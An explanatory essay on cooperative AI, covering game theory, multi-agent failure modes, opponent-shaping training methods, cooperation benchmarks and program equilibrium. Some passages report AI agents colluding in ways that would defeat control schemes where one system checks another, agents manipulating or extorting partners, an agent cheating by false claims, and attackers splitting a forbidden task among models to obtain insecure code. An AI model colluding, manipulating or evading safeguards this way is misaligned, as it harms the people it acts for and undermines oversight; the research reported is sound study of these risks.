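# Cooperative AI as a route to stable outcomes among AI systems and their developers

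## What cooperative AI is and how cooperation fails

Cooperative AI is a field of research on how AI systems, and the people and organisations behind them, can reach outcomes that leave all of them better off. Researchers try to make AI systems able and inclined to find and keep to arrangements that benefit both sides, whether with other AI systems or with people. They also use AI to help people cooperate with one another, for example by searching for compromises in a dispute or monitoring whether the parties keep an agreement.

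Several developers, meaning the companies and state programmes that train the most advanced AI systems, compete with one another, and their systems increasingly interact. Can research on cooperation help keep such a world stable? The question covers cooperation among AI systems, such as two software agents that bargain for different owners, and cooperation among the developers. Success at one level does not ensure success at the other. Two agents might bargain flawlessly while the companies that trained them race ahead with too little testing, and two companies that had agreed to slow down might still sell trading agents that together wreck a market.

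### Origins of the field

*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) set out an early research agenda for preventing catastrophic failures of cooperation among actors with very powerful AI. Clifton worried that the losses from failed bargaining might grow massively as the parties become more capable. The agenda came from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which focuses on s-risks, or risks of suffering on a vast scale, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry.

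*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, late 2020) did the most to establish the field's name and scope. It proposed that AI researchers treat cooperation as a subject in its own right and grouped the necessary capabilities under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It also called for more work on mixed-motive settings, in which agents' interests partly agree and partly clash, because trust and deception hardly matter among agents that all pursue one goal.

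*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* inspired the work of the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to GovAI's page on the paper. The charity's founders announced it in a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. A Swiss nonprofit, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, committed $15 million. An early page of the foundation lists Dafoe among the prospective trustees, along with Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Cooperative skills can serve bad ends, since an agent that can commit to a fair deal can also commit to a threat. The foundation therefore looks for research that advances broadly beneficial capabilities faster than those equally useful for deception or coercion.

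In February 2025 the foundation published its first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which has more than forty authors, including Clifton. The report turns from the capabilities that cooperation needs to the ways groups of AI agents go wrong, including cooperation that nobody outside the group would want. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) draws on the report's classification for a category of risks that tests of single agents cannot predict.

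### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the reasoning in the field starts from game theory, where a game is any situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The parties are called players, and a payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player.

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), historians usually credit its discovery to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who tried it out on two colleagues at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The story of two prisoners tempted to confess came later, from the mathematician Albert Tucker. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other will do. With a common choice of payoffs, A's first and B's second, the game looks like this:

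| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same holds for B, so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could get 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

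Two motives push players towards defection, and Clifton measures each. "Greed" is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, here 5 − 3 = 2. "Fear" is the loss from cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too, here 1 − 0 = 1. A game can involve fear without greed. In the stag hunt, joint cooperation gives each player 3 and a lone defector gets only 2, so there is no greed. A lone cooperator still gets 0, against 1 for mutual defection, so fear remains. Joint cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria, and a player who doubts that the other will cooperate will defect. Reassurance can solve a stag hunt, but a true prisoner's dilemma also needs something that makes the losses from defecting exceed the gains.

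### What changes when the game repeats

Repeating the game can penalize defection. Suppose that A and B play the same game again and again, and let *w* be the weight each puts on the next round relative to the present one. This weight can represent patience or the probability that there will be a next round. Suppose also that both players cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this rule the Grim Strategy.

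A player who always cooperates under this rule collects 3 in every round:

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)

A player who defects now collects 5 once, and then 1 in every later round:

5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Cooperation is at least as good when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, and so

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

If the next round counts for at least half as much as this one, neither player gains by defecting. The threat is also believable, because defecting is the best reply to a player who will always defect.

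The result depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. If both know that the game ends at round 100, they have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have none in round 99 either, and so on back to the first round. (People in experiments mostly do not behave this way until near the end.) The result also depends on nobody making a mistake. Under the Grim Strategy one slip ends cooperation for good, so if each round carries a 1% chance of a slip, cooperation lasts 100 rounds on average. Tit for Tat, a milder rule that copies the opponent's last move, does better but still not well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any steady rate of error reduces what two such players earn per round in a long game to the average of the four payoffs, which here is 2.25 instead of 3. Players who sometimes forgive a defection do better, as long as errors are rare.

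### Three kinds of failure among AI systems

The prisoner's dilemma shows only one way that agents can miss a good outcome. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether their cooperation is desirable.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal. For example, driving on the left is as safe as driving on the right, as long as everyone does the same. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian rule of pulling over to the left, then put the two on the same simulated road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training. The models are old and the set-up guarantees a clash of habits, so the figures are a poor guide to how often current systems would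 fail, but the experiment illustrates that two agents can each be competent alone and still fail together. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to reduce this kind of failure over time.

Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ, when a better outcome for all of them was available. In this sense it includes costly lawsuits and the exhaustion of a fishery as well as violence. In GovSim, a set of simulations by Piatti and colleagues, groups of language-model agents shared a lake, a pasture or the right to pollute, and each agent gained by taking more. The best of the 15 models tested in 2024 sustained the resource in only 54% of cases. When one agent overused a resource, others often responded by taking more themselves.

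The third failure is collusion, which is cooperation among agents that harms others or defeats the purpose of keeping the agents separate. From 2017, many German petrol stations adopted programs that set prices automatically. Economists later found that profit margins had risen by 28% in markets with two competing stations. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the programs had adapted to collude at drivers' expense. The evidence is indirect, because it shows higher margins rather than an agreement between the programs, but it comes from a real market, and the result could have arisen without anyone intending it. Collusion also matters for AI safety because several proposals for controlling advanced AI have one system check another, and they fail if the two work together.

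More cooperation is not always better, because an AI system that is good at finding common ground with other agents may also collude with agents it should not cooperate with.

### Seven mechanisms behind the failures

Hammond and colleagues then list seven "risk factors", mechanisms that can lead to any of the three failures largely regardless of the agents' goals.

Information asymmetries arise when one agent knows something relevant that another does not. For example, if the seller of a good used car cannot prove its condition and the buyer will not take the seller's word, a sale that would benefit both falls through. AI agents that bargain for different owners face the same problem. Each must decide how much to demand without knowing the least the other will accept, and sometimes both demand too much to reach a deal. Greater intelligence alone may not solve this problem, because it comes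 from incentives to hide information.

Even when the parties know all the facts, a deal can fail for lack of commitment and trust if one party cannot show that it will keep its side later. A device that binds an agent to its word can help, but it can also make the agent's threats more credible. The Soviet Union, for example, built a system known as Dead Hand to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The system was valuable as a deterrent because it was hard to stop, which also made it dangerous.

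Other mechanisms depend on the number of agents and the speed of their interactions. Network effects turn small local faults into large ones. In one experiment, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. By the eighth rewrite, the share of factual questions it could still answer correctly from the text had fallen from about 96% to under 60%. A network also fails all at once if most of its agents run on the same few models and share a flaw. Destabilising dynamics appear when agents keep adjusting to one another. In 2011, two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million by reacting to each other. More seriously, the stock market crash of 6 May 2010 wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not start it.

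Selection pressures work more slowly, as training and the market favor some traits over others. If developers select agents for beating rivals rather than for doing well, one agent's loss counts as another's gain, so deception or spite can help an agent get selected. In one simulation where agents' interests partly conflicted, an agent learned to manipulate the others through a shared communication channel.

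Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that no member has. For example, a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could. Moderation programs that each only filter posts or raise engagement could together shift the political views of a site's users. Emergent agency is the most speculative of the seven, and Hammond and colleagues knew of no case among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk.

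Researchers have tested multi-agent security in experiments. Attackers can divide a forbidden task among agents that are each safe alone. When Jones and colleagues asked language models for code with security holes, single models succeeded less than 3% of the time, while a capable, cautious model combined with a weaker, unguarded one succeeded 43% of the time. Hostile agents can also send hidden messages or corrupt what other agents learn, and cooperation suffers when nobody can identify the cheaters.

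The factors overlap and reinforce one another. A conflict may begin because each side has private information, escalate because each side reacts faster than people can intervene, and continue because neither side can credibly promise to stop.

### The same failures among developers

If A and B are two developers, cooperating means holding back from a dangerous step, such as faster growth in capabilities or an attack on a rival, usually on condition that others hold back too. Defecting means going ahead. Clifton notes that political scientists have long modelled arms races between states in this way. Both sides would prefer joint disarmament, but neither wants to disarm alone.

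All three failures can also occur between developers. Two developers miscoordinate if both want to pause at the same level of danger but measure danger by different tests, so that one stops and the other does not. They are in conflict if they race when both would rather avoid it. They collude against their customers or the public if they agree to keep prices high or safety standards low.

The same risk factors also apply to developers. A developer can hide its progress, and a promise to stay behind is hard to make binding. Hammond and colleagues mention a hypothesis that a similar commitment problem contributed to the First World War. On this account, Germany feared Russia's growing power, and Russia could not credibly promise not to use that power to expand.

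The repeated game shows where restraint among developers is most fragile. The threshold of 0.5 assumed that a rival notices a defection at once. If the rival needs one extra round to notice, the defector collects 5 twice before the punishment starts, and the necessary weight on the next round rises to about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5). A milder punishment also raises the threshold. If mutual racing were worth 2 to each side instead of 1, the threshold would be (5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about 0.67. A developer that expects a single advance to settle the contest has little reason to give the next round any weight, so threats about later rounds will not deter it. Actual races have more players and more uncertainty, which formal race models try to capture.

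The two levels also affect each other. AI systems might help developers monitor an agreement or find terms that all can accept. But systems that faithfully serve their principals, the people or organisations they act for, can still come into conflict when those principals' interests diverge. Hammond and colleagues argue that the combined results can be disastrous.

### Why a stable outcome can be a bad one

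A multipolar world has several powerful actors, none of which can dictate to the rest, while a unipolar world has one dominant actor. Scholars of international relations have long disputed which distribution of power is safest. Clifton grants that a unipolar world looks safer at first if the aim is to avoid conflict, at least once the dominant actor has secured its position, but actors may race to become dominant.

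An outcome in a multipolar world is stable if no actor gains by leaving it and it survives small mistakes and changes in circumstances. An equilibrium only has to meet the first condition. For example, mutual restraint under the Grim Strategy is an equilibrium whenever *w* is at least 0.5, but a single misread signal ends it.

Mutual racing is stable. If the other developer will race whatever happens, racing is the best reply, whether the game lasts one round or a thousand. Mistakes do little damage, because a developer that pauses by accident loses one round and then resumes racing. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but cooperation is not the only equilibrium. The folk theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, implies that for any share of rounds from none to all, there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate in exactly that share. The equilibrium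 a group reaches depends on what the players expect of one another, and a group that starts out mutually suspicious can stay that way. Collusion can also be stable, and it harms people outside the group.

### Four views

Opinions differ on how much cooperative AI can do to bring about outcomes that are both good and stable:

- Developers should train AI systems to cooperate, because the necessary skills and dispositions may not appear by themselves and will matter more as AI agents take over more dealings between people.
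- AI systems can make commitments that they prove to each other, for instance by letting others inspect their code, and can thereby avoid conflicts that human negotiators could not.
- The cooperation that matters most is among developers, who should agree to hold back from dangerous steps as long as their rivals do the same.
- Cooperative AI is either unnecessary, because capable systems will cooperate without special training, or not enough, because it leaves the deeper sources of danger in place.

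## The case for training AI systems to cooperate

Advocates of training AI systems to cooperate claim that cooperation takes skills an otherwise capable system can lack, and that ordinary training does not reliably supply them. Dafoe and colleagues argued for the first claim in 2020, and researchers have since tested the second in experiments.

Dafoe and colleagues want AI researchers to build cooperative machines and tools and to contribute to the wider science of cooperation. They distinguish this work from alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its user or developer intends. Alignment is a "vertical" problem, because the human has priority over the machine. Cooperative AI addresses the "horizontal" problem among several parties whose wishes all count, and it takes those wishes as given. For example, two purchasing agents that are perfectly aligned with their owners may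 still miss a deal that would suit both owners.

AI research had largely neglected such problems. Its best-known multiplayer successes were in chess, go and poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and two players have no reason to cooperate. Using a rough keyword count, Dafoe and colleagues found that 10–15% of the multi-agent work cited in machine-learning papers concerned pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers. Yet pure conflict is rare. Of the 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes, the great majority give the players some common interest.

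Dafoe and five co-authors made a similar point in *Cooperative AI*, the 2021 commentary in *Nature*. They wrote that self-driving cars were getting better at handling the physical world but were still novices at coordinating with other cars and with pedestrians. According to an extract from the University of Waterloo, they wanted research on cooperative games, norms, and tools that promote cooperation, done together with psychologists, lawyers, historians and economists.

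### The four capabilities

*Understanding* means predicting what others will do, which often requires knowing what they want and believe. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of two researchers, Row and Column, who each choose between problems C and D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work together. Row's payoffs come first:

| | Column picks C | Column picks D |
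|---|---|---|
| Row picks C | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 |
| Row picks D | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |

If Row knows what Column wants, Row picks C and both get 1. If Row is unsure and thinks Column will pick C with probability *p*, picking C is worth *p* − 0.1(1 − *p*) to Row and picking D is worth 1 − *p*, so D looks better whenever *p* is below about 0.52. Row then works alone for 0 and Column works alone for 0.5, even though neither is selfish, because Row didn't know what Column wanted.

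*Communication* helps when knowing the payoffs is not enough. In the stag hunt, a player's only reason to defect is doubt that the other will cooperate. If one player announces that it will cooperate and the other believes it, both have a reason to follow through. Systems need some shared vocabulary to communicate. For example, a self-driving car that cannot interpret a police officer's wave will not know that it should cross the junction. When interests clash, a system must also judge what to believe. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. One may announce a plan to drive straight on, but the other can pretend not to have heard, and they may crash even though they could talk.

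*Commitment* means making a promise or threat credible. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each player gains by defecting, even if both know everything and can talk freely. The dilemma disappears if one player can bind itself to cooperate if and only if the other does, because the other must then choose between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Software agents might do this by showing each other their code. An unconditional promise is easier to make but would not help, because the other player would exploit it. Similarly, a driver who would otherwise let another car cross its lane may refuse because it can't be sure that the car will keep moving and not stop there.

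*Institutions* are the conventions, norms and formal rules that shape what agents expect of one another. A file-sharing network fails if everyone downloads and nobody shares. Users can respond with a norm of refusing to share files with those who don't share theirs, and the network's designers can later turn the norm into a rule that slows service for free riders. An AI system needs to recognise such rules, including unwritten ones, and sometimes to help enforce them.

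### Ability and disposition

A system may have all four capabilities and still choose not to cooperate, because being able to cooperate doesn't make it inclined to. More skill can also reduce cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues cite experiments in which people gave more to a common fund when they had to decide quickly, which suggests that reflection can lead people to consider defecting.

A disposition to cooperate also fails without skill, because an agent that always cooperates and never notices cheating invites others to cheat. Tit for Tat avoids this problem by punishing defection. It starts by cooperating, returns to cooperation as soon as the other player does, and is simple enough for the other player to understand. Much of the research on training aims to produce agents that behave roughly this way.

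### Why independent learners end up defecting

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Suppose two such learners play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, starting with random behaviour. At first, neither learner's next move depends much on what the other has just done, so defecting earns more reward in every round, as it does in a single game. Both learners therefore shift towards defection. Tit for Tat would earn more in the long run, but only with a partner that responds to it. Once both always defect, neither can gain by changing alone.

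Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, argued that learners fail to cooperate because each treats the other as a fixed part of its surroundings, although the other is learning too. In their version of the game, each player loses 1 point per round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98 points per round, which is almost constant defection.

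In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that language models fall into this trap even though they have absorbed human norms from text. The team trained models from several families with standard reinforcement learning, with each agent maximising its own reward. In a disguised prisoner's dilemma, all the models started out more cooperative than a purely greedy player but became greedier during training.

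The same happened in Trust-and-Split, a game that Piche and colleagues designed to make communication matter. In each round, two players divide some coins. Each has a secret hand of rock, paper or scissors, and a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message and then says how many coins they want. Over many rounds, both do best if they report their hands truthfully and let the winner take everything. The trained models reported their hands truthfully but then claimed all the coins anyway, even though nobody had rewarded greed as such.

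### Opponent shaping

Opponent shaping is a family of training methods that address this blind spot. An agent takes into account how its own behaviour will change what the other agent learns next. The method of Foerster and colleagues, known as LOLA, was an early example. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the settings that determine how agents 1 and 2 behave, and let V₁ and V₂ be the total rewards that they can expect. An independent learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁ and treats θ₂ as fixed. A LOLA agent goes through three steps:

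1. It predicts the other agent's next learning step. An ordinary learner will move θ₂ in the direction that raises V₂, so Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂, where η is the size of the step.
2. It estimates its own reward after that step: V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂.
3. It adjusts θ₁ to raise this estimate. Because Δθ₂ itself depends on θ₁, the adjustment has two parts:

change in θ₁ = δ ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

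The first part is ordinary learning, with step size δ. The second combines how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's behaviour with how much agent 1 can influence what agent 2 learns. If agent 1 becomes slightly more likely to punish defection, it may lose some reward now, but defection also becomes less profitable for agent 2, whose next update moves towards cooperation. The second part includes agent 1's later gain from that change.

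With LOLA, both agents learned Tit for Tat in 81% of runs, compared with 20.8% for independent learners, and the average reward rose to −1.06. Foerster and colleagues also paired the two kinds of learner. The table shows what the agent named on the left earned per round:

| | Partner learns independently | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Learns independently | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| Uses LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

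An agent did better with LOLA whichever method its partner used. This suggests that a developer could gain from training its agents with LOLA without waiting for its rivals to agree. However, the evidence comes from one simple game, and Foerster and colleagues left open whether an adversary using other methods could exploit a LOLA agent.

LOLA was also limited by its need for the other agent's internal settings, or at least an estimate of them. In one game, two agents collect coins, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, but only about 60% when they had to estimate each other's settings. LOLA also assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the result as "arrogant" behaviour, in which each agent expects to steer the other without adapting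 in return. The amount of computation also grows with the square of the number of settings, which makes LOLA impractical for language models with billions of them.

### Shaping with language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) was the first paper to try opponent shaping with language models. Its method needs no access to the other agent's settings. The two agents play five episodes of 20 rounds each. The ordinary learner updates after each episode, while the shaper sees a running count of past outcomes and updates only after all five. The shaper can therefore learn which behaviour leads the other agent to change in ways that benefit the shaper.

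In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners each scored 1 point per round, while the shaper scored 3.96 and its partner 0.10. Garcia Segura and colleagues then changed the shaper's rewards so that mutual cooperation gave it the highest reward. Every run then ended in cooperation, and the partner scored 2.86 even though its own rewards had not changed. Shaping also helped in the stag hunt, where it raised both players' scores from 1.30 to 3.96. The shaper's rewards determined whether it used the same skill to exploit its partner or to cooperate, so training the skill alone is not enough to produce cooperation.

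Piche and colleagues tried to train the skill and the disposition together. They adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which Duque and colleagues had developed for smaller networks. An action's "advantage" is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result in that situation. Ordinary training strengthens an action at time *t* in proportion to the agent's own advantage, A₁(*t*). Advantage Alignment replaces this with

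A₁(*t*) + βγ A₂(*t*) · Σ γ^(*t*−*k*) A₁(*k*), summed over all earlier times *k*,

where A₂ is the other agent's advantage, γ gives recent events more weight than distant ones, and β sets the strength of the added term. If the agent has done well recently, the sum is positive and training favours actions that also help the other agent. If it has done badly, the sum is negative and training favours actions that hurt the other agent. The rule thus encourages reciprocity.

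Piche and colleagues compared three kinds of agent in Trust-and-Split. Greedy agents had learned from their own rewards, and unconditional cooperators from the sum of both players' rewards. The table shows each agent's average reward per round:

| | With its own kind | Against a greedy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

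The unconditional cooperators did almost as well as possible among themselves but badly against greedy agents. The agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation but lost little to greedy agents. They also took some advantage of unconditional cooperators, earning 44.9 to the cooperators' 37.1.

In a harder test, Piche and colleagues froze one agent and trained another to earn as much as possible against it. Against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI running with little reasoning, the new agent learned to cheat. It sometimes insisted that scissors beat rock, and GPT-OSS-120B gave in. Against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the best strategy the new agent found was to cooperate. This result is the most useful one for a world with many developers, because a developer cannot choose how its rivals train their agents. Advantage Alignment needs both agents'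 rewards during training, but a developer can provide these by using copies of its own model, and the finished agent does not need them. The method is not yet reliable, as two of eight training runs produced greedy agents.

A newer approach does without special shaping rules. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained small networks with ordinary reinforcement learning and varied their partners. In half its games of 100 rounds an agent met another learner, and in the other half it met a fixed strategy chosen at random. Nobody told it which kind of partner it faced. The agents learned to cooperate with each other, and Weis and colleagues explain this through three steps that they also tested separately:

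1. Varied partners teach an agent to work out whom it is playing and to adapt within a single game.
2. An agent that adapts is open to extortion. When Weis and colleagues froze such an agent and trained another against it, the second learned to push the first into cooperating on unfair terms.
3. When two extortionists meet, each pushes the other towards cooperation, and further training reinforces the change.

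Agents ended up defecting against each other when they knew from the start whom they faced, or when they only ever met other learners. Language models already adapt within a conversation, so Weis and colleagues expect the approach to scale. Piche and colleagues also varied the partners, by having models play against older versions of themselves, but the models still became greedy without the Advantage Alignment term. This suggests some caution, although older versions of one model may be too alike to provide the necessary variety. Another concern is that agents learn extortion on the way to cooperation and might use it elsewhere.

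### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together may cooperate only because they have learned each other's habits, so a useful test has to include agents they haven't trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced about 85 such test scenarios, each combining a game with a background population of other players. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the agents being tested already know the game, so a poor result points to trouble with the social situation rather than the rules.

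The Concordia contest, held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, extended this idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes the design and results. Agents acted in simulated stories where they talked freely and a "game master" program decided what happened. They haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, played games on a reality show and negotiated an alliance between two villages threatened by raiders. In a fifth setting, workers decided whether to strike. A large enough strike raised everyone's wages, but each worker earned more that day by going to work.

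The contest had two kinds of scenario. In "resident" scenarios, most players were copies of the agent under test and a few were outsiders, which showed whether the agent's cooperation could continue when newcomers joined. In "visitor" scenarios, the agent was in the minority and had to fit in with the others' customs. Most scenarios rewarded cooperation, but some included partners who would not cooperate, to expose agents that trusted everyone. All 25 teams used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and competed only on the code they built around it. They did not see the final scenarios in advance.

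The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible score in a scenario. Only five agents clearly beat a simple baseline the organisers called the "rational agent". Scores fell by 10 to 20 percentage points in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline most in their skill at persuasion, while the weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

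These scores are weak evidence of the limits of language models in general. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, and it sometimes produced irrelevant output. Several teams also reported much higher scores on the practice scenarios than on the final ones, so they may have tuned their agents too closely to the practice set. The drop is still informative, because an agent that cooperates only in situations its designers foresaw is of limited use among other developers' agents.

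### The argument for starting early

Dafoe and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, work on cooperation is more valuable the earlier it happens. Cooperation depends on shared vocabularies, norms, precedents and protocols, which become hard to change once many parties rely on them. For example, switching the side of the road a country drives on is much easier with a hundred cars than with ten million, and no driver can make the switch alone. They also note that maintaining a good arrangement is easier than reaching one, because agents that already cooperate can see that it works, while agents stuck in a bad arrangement have to imagine a better one and move to it together.

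Social dilemmas already occur among AI agents. Piche and colleagues mention programs that gathered training data from small code-hosting sites. Each program gained by downloading more, and together they knocked some of the sites offline. Technology companies have begun to publish protocols that let agents from different organisations deal with one another, so some of the standards that Dafoe and colleagues had in mind are taking shape.

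The argument is stronger for protocols than for the agents' own habits. A developer can replace the model behind millions of agents at once, so bad habits need not last. A protocol that many companies share is much harder to replace. But early standards can also lock in mistakes, especially if their designers do not yet know how agents will fail. This is a reason to start research early and write standards that can be revised, rather than rush to settle the rules.

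### Whether results from small games transfer

Much of this evidence comes from games far simpler than the situations that the most capable AI systems will face. Each LOLA agent in the prisoner's dilemma consisted of five numbers: its probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Players in such games know the payoffs and have two options, one of which is clearly cooperative. In a real negotiation, the parties may disagree about what counts as cooperation. Most of the training experiments also involved only two players, and the language models that learned to cooperate were small.

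The methods do not always transfer, even between small models. When Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to Olmo 3 7B, which is about the same size as the model they had used before, all three training runs broke down and the model produced garbled text. They had kept the earlier settings, so tuning might have fixed the problem.

Defenders of this research can reply that the failure comes from incentives, not the size of the agents. Small networks trained for their own reward became greedy in 1996, and so did language models in 2025, despite what they had learned from human text. A larger model may pursue its reward more skilfully, but that skill does not by itself reduce the reward for greed. Researchers have also extended the remedy from agents defined by five numbers to language models that bargain in ordinary English.

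The reply is more convincing about the problem than about the solution. Piche and colleagues found greed in every model family they tested, without trying to induce it. Getting agents to cooperate took a new training rule and further changes to keep the training stable, and it worked in one family. A developer that trains agents purely for their own reward in mixed-motive settings should therefore expect some greed, but cannot yet count on opponent shaping to remove it from a frontier model.

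## The case for commitments that AI systems can prove to each other

Training can make an agent inclined to cooperate, but a partner that cannot inspect the agent has to take this on trust. Because AI systems are software, an owner can instead show an agent's code to another party, and the code can bind the agent to act in a certain way. People can't let others inspect their minds like this, so AI systems may be able to reach agreements that human negotiators cannot.

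### Why rational parties fight

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why states go to war when war destroys things both sides value. Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100. Each would win a war with probability 0.5 and would lose 20 by fighting, whatever the outcome. War is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each side more than 30. If they fight anyway, something must have stopped them from finding such a split or keeping to it. Fearon considered three explanations: private information, inability to commit and indivisible stakes.

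Private information can make a rational party knowingly risk war. Suppose A may have a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 0.8. With the weapon, war is worth 60 to A and nothing to B. B can offer A 60, which A accepts in either case, and keep 40. Or B can offer 30, which A accepts only if it has no weapon, and keep 70. If B thinks there is a 25% chance that A has the weapon, the low offer is worth 0.75 × 70 = 52.5 to B. That is more than the 40 B would keep with the high offer, so B makes the low offer and accepts a 25% risk of war. A could announce that it has the weapon, but B would not believe it, because A would gain from saying so even if it had none.

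An inability to commit can cause war even when neither side has secrets. Suppose both sides know that next year A will get a weapon that would let it reduce B's payoff to almost nothing. B can secure a payoff of 30 by fighting now. A would promise B 40 permanently, but nothing would make A keep that promise once it was stronger, so B attacks.

Some stakes, such as a throne or a holy site, are hard to divide. The parties could still toss a coin or compensate the loser, so a settlement often depends on whether anything can make the loser accept the result.

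Clifton's agenda builds on this literature. Inspectable code could in principle help with each of the three causes, because it might reveal private information, bind an agent to a promise and enforce the result of a coin toss.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that readable code makes cooperation possible in a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and each program can read the other before it acts. Both players submit the following program:

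- If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
- Otherwise, defect.

The payoffs are again 5 for exploiting a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. If both players submit the program, each copy detects that the other's code matches its own and cooperates, so both players earn 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and earns at most 1. Neither player gains by changing its program alone, so the two programs form a program equilibrium. The players don't need later rounds to punish each other, because the program already defects against any other program.

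In any game, each player has a minimum payoff that the others cannot stop it from getting. In the prisoner's dilemma, this minimum is 1. Tennenholtz also proved that programs can make any outcome an equilibrium if it gives each player at least its minimum and the players could produce it by choosing independently.

Tennenholtz's program is fragile because it requires an exact match. One extra space makes two such programs defect against each other, as Oesterheld explains in the AI safety podcast episode *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). They also defect if one player writes "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", which means the same thing in different words. Players can avoid this by agreeing on the text in advance, but developers who work separately may never do so.

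### Cooperation without identical code

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that responds to what the other program does and ignores how its author wrote it:

1. With a small probability ε, cooperate immediately.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and copy its move.

Without the first step, two copies would simulate each other forever. With ε = 0.1, each program in the chain has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately, so the chain ends after nine simulations on average. The last program cooperates, the program simulating it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore cooperate and earn 3.

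Suppose that B instead submits a program that always defects. A's program cooperates 10% of the time and otherwise copies B's defection, so B earns

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4,

which is less than 3. Defecting only some of the time does not help B either. If B's program cooperates with probability *p*, A's program cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9*p*, and B's average payoff works out at 1.4 + 2.5*p* − 0.9*p*². This rises steadily as *p* increases and reaches 3 when B always cooperates. With these payoffs, the program is an equilibrium against itself for any ε up to one third.

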